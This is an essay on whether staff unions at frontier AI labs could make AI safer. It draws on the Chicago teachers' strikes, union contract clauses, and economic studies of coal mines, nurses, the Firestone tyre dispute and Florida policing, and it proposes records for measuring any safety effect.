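In 2012 the teachers struck for seven school days. The city asked a judge to order them back to work, partly on the grounds that they were really striking over subjects the law excluded. The judge put off the hearing for two days, and the union ended the strike before the hearing, so no court decided whether an unresolved dispute over pay made the strike lawful.

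The union went further in 2019, when it asked the city to provide affordable housing. Many pupils were homeless or at risk of becoming so, but Mayor Lori Lightfoot said a teachers' contract was the wrong place for housing policy. About 25,000 teachers struck for 11 school days. They won a commitment to put a nurse and a social worker in every school by 2023, and $35 million a year to reduce overcrowded classes. On housing, they got only extra school staff to support homeless pupils. The union had wanted a three-year contract but accepted five years, and it did not get the extra preparation time it sought for elementary teachers.

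The housing demand got into the contract only after it became a demand about school jobs. The staffing demands did better because they were about jobs from the start. Illinois repealed the special restriction on Chicago in 2021, after the union had lobbied for years.

An AI union could copy part of this. It might draft demands with hospitals that use the company's models, or with parents worried about chatbots, and campaign for them during talks on pay and workload. But most of these public demands would be permissive subjects, so the union would have to be willing to settle without them. And while Chicago's mayor needed the votes of people with children in the schools, a lab's managers answer mainly to investors and customers, who may want the next model as soon as possible.

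### Which clauses limited the product

| Agreement | Limit on the product or service | Closest sample demand |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | None announced | None |
| ZeniMax | None, apart from general principles | None |
| Writers Guild | No ban on AI scripts, but less saving from using them | 2, a right of refusal, for AI tools only |
| Politico | AI used in newsgathering must meet ethical standards and have human oversight | 5, no release of a model that fails its tests |
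| Ziff Davis | A human editor must review AI content | 3, staff and time for safety tests |
| New York nurses | A maximum number of patients per nurse | 3, staff and time for safety tests |
| University of California nurses | A role for nurses in choosing and checking technology | 4, an oversight body with staff seats |
| Chicago teachers | More nurses and social workers, and money for smaller classes | 3, staff and time for safety tests |

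Only the two news contracts directly restrict what a company may publish. The nurses and teachers won a minimum amount of human work in a service, which improves the service but doesn't give them control over it. The Kickstarter and ZeniMax agreements restrict only how the company treats its staff, and the Hollywood agreement mostly does the same. None of these agreements forbids sales to a particular customer, as the sixth sample demand would.

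The clauses that helped outsiders most also protect the members' own work. Politico's Report-Builder cited articles by named journalists, whose reputations could suffer if it misrepresented their work. A nurse with too many patients has a worse shift and may be blamed for a mistake. Members will strike or pay lawyers over such problems even if they have no wider cause. Testers at a frontier lab have a similar interest if the company publishes safety reports based on their work. Engineers who object to a customer have a weaker interest, because the sale may not change their daily work.

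Politico's clause also held the company to standards it had already adopted. Frontier labs publish safety policies, so a union could ask for a clause requiring every release to comply with the company's own policy and allowing an arbitrator to check. Managers might find that hard to refuse in public. The contract would also need to specify who could change the policy.

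## Whether unions have made outsiders safer: hospitals, tyres, policing and mines

No frontier lab has recognised a staff union, so nobody can yet measure whether one would make AI safer. Economists have measured unions' effects on safety in other industries, with mixed results. Unionised coal mines had fewer deaths than non-union mines, and hospital patients in California had fewer complications after nurses unionised. But more patients died in New York during nurses' strikes, an Illinois factory made dangerous tyres during a labour dispute, and violent misconduct by Florida sheriffs' deputies rose after they won the right to bargain collectively.

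For an AI lab, the reasons behind these effects matter more than their size. A union might help by making it safer to report a danger, or by improving working conditions that also affect the public. It might do harm if a dispute makes people work less carefully, or if its contract protects someone who should be dismissed.

### Reporting hazards in coal mines

Miners who notice a weak roof may keep quiet if they fear losing their jobs. The United Mine Workers of America has safety committees that carry out their own inspections and accompany government inspectors. In extreme cases, the committees can shut down a dangerous section of a mine under an agreement with a group of coal companies.

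Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injuries at union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Her main analysis covered 2,635 mines, of which 355 had a union for at least part of that time. She adjusted for differences such as size, age and productivity, and found that the results depended on how easily an injury could go unreported:

| Type of injury | Rate at union mines compared with others | How easily it goes unreported |
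|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as repetitive strain | 35% higher | Very easily |
| All injuries | 15% higher | Fairly easily |
| Traumatic, such as fractures and burns | 24% lower | With difficulty |
| Deaths | 65% lower | Hardly ever |

It is unlikely that unions prevent fractures but cause repetitive strain. Morantz's explanation is that union miners report minor injuries that other miners don't. The estimate for deaths is imprecise because only 353 miners died, 75 of them at union mines. The true reduction in deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 83%.

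The main weakness is that union and non-union mines may differ in ways Morantz couldn't measure, such as the miners' age, experience and pay. She also looked at 164 mines that gained or lost a union. Deaths were still much lower when these mines had a union, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Morantz puts little weight on this check because many of the mines had changed owners or cut production sharply around the same time. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work because the government agency that supplied the union records did not let Morantz share them.

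Studies of mines in the 1970s had found no such benefit. Even in Morantz's data, the difference in traumatic injuries was small until about 1999, then exceeded 30%. She suspects the union needed time to train its safety committees. "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture," a union official told her. A new union at an AI lab might therefore achieve little in its first few years, which could be when its members have the most leverage.

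The finding about reporting probably carries over to AI staff, because a model tester who fears dismissal has the same reason to keep quiet as a miner. This supports the first sample demand, protection for critics. But miners who report a weak roof may be protecting their own lives, and those who report an injury may receive compensation. A tester who reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon gains neither benefit. The evidence from mines therefore can't show how much more often AI staff would report risks to strangers.

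### Nurses and their patients

Nurses' working conditions affect other people more directly, which is why limits on patients per nurse can help both sides of the bed.

Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2014), in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, studied California hospitals from 1996 to 2005. They compared 39 hospitals where nurses voted in a union with 11 where the union lost the vote. They measured 13 outcomes that depend on good nursing, such as infections and pressure sores, and took the list from an earlier medical study so that they couldn't pick only the favourable ones.

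After the vote, the hospitals with a new union did better than the others on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The average improvement was small, about 6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the rates normally vary). The clearest changes were in nervous-system disorders such as delirium, which fell by more than half, and metabolic problems such as diabetic shock, which fell by about 17%. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

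The study's main weakness is the small number of hospitals where the union lost. The economists also compared the 39 hospitals with the rest of California's, including 616 that had held no vote. In that comparison, the improvement appeared only after they adjusted for the earlier decline at hospitals with union campaigns. A hospital might recover from a bad period without a union's help, but Dube and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because hospitals where the union lost did not recover in the same way.

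They could not tell whether higher pay, better morale or more nurses made the difference. The biggest improvement came in the year of the vote, before most contracts could have changed staffing much, which suggests that the union's presence itself helped. California introduced minimum staffing levels in 2004, and hospitals may have begun preparing for them earlier. If so, union staffing clauses explain less of the improvement.

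Other studies had mixed results. *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?* found that deaths from heart attacks were 5.5% lower in California hospitals with unionised nurses, but this may be because better hospitals are more likely to have unions. A national study of nursing homes by Sojourner and colleagues, which Dube and colleagues discuss, found no effect on the quality of care. It compared homes that narrowly voted for a union with homes that narrowly voted against one, which should otherwise be similar.

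Schauf and Schoonjans (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, found that factories had fewer catastrophic releases of toxic chemicals after their workers unionised, but released more toxic waste overall. They concluded that unions put safety ahead of the environment. Staff and outsiders have different interests in this case, because a catastrophic release can kill people on the site, while routine waste mostly affects people elsewhere.

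Staff at an AI lab are usually no closer to a model's dangers than anyone else. In that respect a dangerous model is more like routine waste than an explosion, even if it could do far more damage. Testing is the main exception, because a rushed schedule harms overloaded testers and may also lead them to miss a serious flaw. The hospital evidence therefore supports the third sample demand, for test staff and time, more than it supports a ban on military sales. It can't be used to predict how many flaws an extra tester would catch.

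### Strikes and bitter disputes

A union can improve care in normal times and still endanger patients when it strikes. In *Do Strikes Kill?* (2012), Gruber and Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State over about 20 years. They compared patients admitted during a strike with those admitted to the same hospital at other times and to other hospitals in the region. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

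In an earlier version of the paper, with slightly higher estimates, Gruber and Kleiner calculated that 50 strikes had caused 138 extra deaths among about 38,000 patients. They counted only deaths in hospital within 10 days of admission, so strikes may have brought forward some deaths that would have happened soon afterwards. Hospitals also admitted fewer patients during strikes. Those they admitted were similar in age, income and recorded illnesses, but may have been sicker in ways the records missed.

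Hospitals reportedly hired replacement nurses in 13 of the strikes and admitted about as many patients as usual, yet deaths rose by nearly as much as in the other strikes. The replacements' unfamiliarity with the hospitals may have contributed. After one strike on Long Island, a hospital spokeswoman conceded that working with replacements was not the same as working with people who had been there for years.

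These results don't contradict the California study, because unionised hospitals spend very few days on strike and the California figures already include any harm the strikes did.

Bad feeling may also lower the quality of work before and after a strike. In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres because their treads could separate. The tyres have been linked to 271 deaths, according to Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited*. Many came from a factory in Decatur, Illinois, that had a long strike in the mid-1990s.

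Krueger and Mas, in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared tyres made at Decatur during the dispute with tyres made there at other times and at other Firestone factories. The tyres made during the dispute were about 15 times more likely to lead to a financial claim. They also did worse in the company's own engineering tests. Econ-Atrocity's *Blowout*, a summary of the research, reports the economists' estimate that these tyres caused at least 40 deaths and would have caused twice as many without the recall.

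The timing of the defects suggests that resentment or poor cooperation caused them, rather than replacement workers' lack of skill. Defects were most common in early 1994, when Firestone demanded wage concessions, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements worked alongside returning strikers. Gruber and Kleiner, in their account of the research, say that defects were relatively rare while the factory relied heavily on replacements.

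The main weakness is that this was one dispute at one factory. Firestone denied that the dispute was a cause and blamed "certain manufacturing factors" at Decatur. The company had also introduced rotating 12-hour shifts, as NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* notes, so tired workers may have made some of the mistakes. But other evidence suggests that disputes lower the quality of work. Mas found in 2008 that construction equipment from factories with contract disputes sold second-hand for about 5% less. Chandrasekher found in 2017 that misconduct by New York police increased the longer officers worked under an expired contract.

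A strike at an AI lab need not endanger anyone in the way a hospital strike does, because a lab can delay a new model more safely than a hospital can delay treatment. The strike would become dangerous if the lab kept releasing models while its testers were out and had AI agents or newly hired staff do the tests. That would resemble the New York hospitals that kept admitting patients as usual during strikes. Some staff also have to monitor models already in use for misuse, and a responsible union could let them keep working.

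Decatur suggests a further risk that a union couldn't remove so easily. Much of a good tester's work is following up odd results that nobody else has noticed. A tester who feels cheated over pay might stop doing that, and managers would have trouble telling. The risk depends on the company's behaviour as well as the union's, since the company demanded the concessions at Decatur. A lab that fights its staff's union for two years might therefore make its models less safe, even if nobody goes on strike.

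### Protection for the wrong person

Police unions often negotiate rules that make it harder to investigate or discipline officers. Critics say these rules protect violent officers, while supporters could argue that better pay and morale improve behaviour. In January 2003 the Florida Supreme Court gave county sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively. The ruling provided a way to test these claims, because city police officers do similar work and already had that right.

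Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport (2019), in *Collective Bargaining and Police Misconduct*, used a state database of misconduct to compare the two groups from 1996 to 2015. They estimated that the right to bargain increased violent incidents at sheriffs' offices by about 40%. The average office had recorded only one such incident every two years, so the increase meant one extra incident every five years at a typical office with 210 officers.

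One objection is that unionised offices may only have begun recording complaints more formally. The economists reply that incidents also seemed to rise at offices that never signed a contract, where that explanation is less likely. But the rise there was smaller and might have been chance.

A second study, Goncalves (2019), compared Florida agencies where a union won its election with those where it lost, and found only a small effect that could have been due to chance. Dharmapala and colleagues consider the two studies fairly consistent. They too had trouble showing that a signed contract added to the effect of having the right to bargain.

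They also didn't trace the rise to any particular disciplinary rule. Florida law already gave officers strong protection, including the right to see witness statements before investigators interviewed them, so contracts could add less. The study therefore fits the theory that protection from discipline shields misconduct, but doesn't establish it.

AI staff who want protection for critics should still take seriously the possibility that it could also shield misconduct. A clause that allows dismissal only for "just cause" covers an engineer who reports a failed safety test, but it also covers one who hides the result to meet a deadline. If the engineer who hid the result could see all the evidence before answering questions, the lab might never find out what happened. A contract could ban punishment for raising a safety concern, while letting the company take anyone suspected of hiding results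 off sensitive work, on full pay, until an investigation ends.

The police comparison also has limits. An officer acting alone can injure someone in a few seconds. At an AI lab, executives usually decide whether to release a model, and they wouldn't be in the bargaining unit. A union contract there would therefore protect fewer of the people most responsible for harm.

### Rare and delayed harm

None of these methods would work well if researchers only counted serious AI incidents. Suppose a lab releases ten models a year, one in ten causes a serious incident, and a union would halve that rate. Over two years, the lab could expect two incidents without a union and one with it, a difference that could easily be luck. Dube and colleagues had almost 5,000 yearly records from hospitals and still couldn't tell whether unions reduced deaths.

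Delay would make the problem worse. Firestone's recall came more than three years after the Decatur dispute ended. By the time an AI model's harm became clear, the lab might have replaced the model several times and many of the people who tested it might have left.

In *Labor Unions and Product Quality Failures*, Kini, Shen, Shenoy and Subramanian found that unionised American firms had more product recalls. They also used close union elections to address the possibility that firms with worse products are more likely to unionise. Marginal Revolution's *Labor Unions Reduce Product Quality* (2022) takes the result as evidence that unions make products worse, and it may be right. But a recall requires someone to discover and admit a fault, so some of the extra recalls could be due to staff being less afraid to report faults. If a unionised AI lab disclosed dangerous flaws more often than its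 competitors, outsiders would not know from that alone whether its systems were worse or its staff were more willing to report flaws.

Morantz's comparison of injuries suggests a way round it. A lab could record some problems that depend on staff speaking up and others that outsiders would find anyway:

| What to record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns staff raise, and the company's response | Whether people speak more freely | More concerns could mean more danger or less fear |
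| Tests planned, completed and skipped before each release | Whether a staffing clause changes the work | Managers could plan fewer tests |
| Results of the same outside tests on every new model | Whether the models themselves get safer | Developers could train models to pass |
| Serious flaws that users or governments find after release | Harm the lab can't easily hide | There may be too few to compare |
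| Dates of union votes, contracts, disputes and strikes | Whether problems follow bargaining or conflict | Launches and disputes may coincide |

The most convincing sign of improvement would be staff raising more concerns while outsiders find fewer serious flaws. If both concerns and flaws increased, the models might be getting worse, or simply more capable. Researchers would need to compare them with models of similar ability from labs without a union.

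They would also need records from at least two years before the union vote, to check whether safety was already changing. Agreeing on the measures before the vote would stop either side from choosing measures that favour it. An outside body should hold the data and let other researchers use it, which Morantz could not arrange for the mines she studied.

Google DeepMind might provide a partial comparison if its London staff win union recognition and their American colleagues remain without a union. Both groups work on Gemini, so researchers could not credit a safer model to one office. But they could compare how often each office's staff raised concerns and how often managers told them to skip a test.
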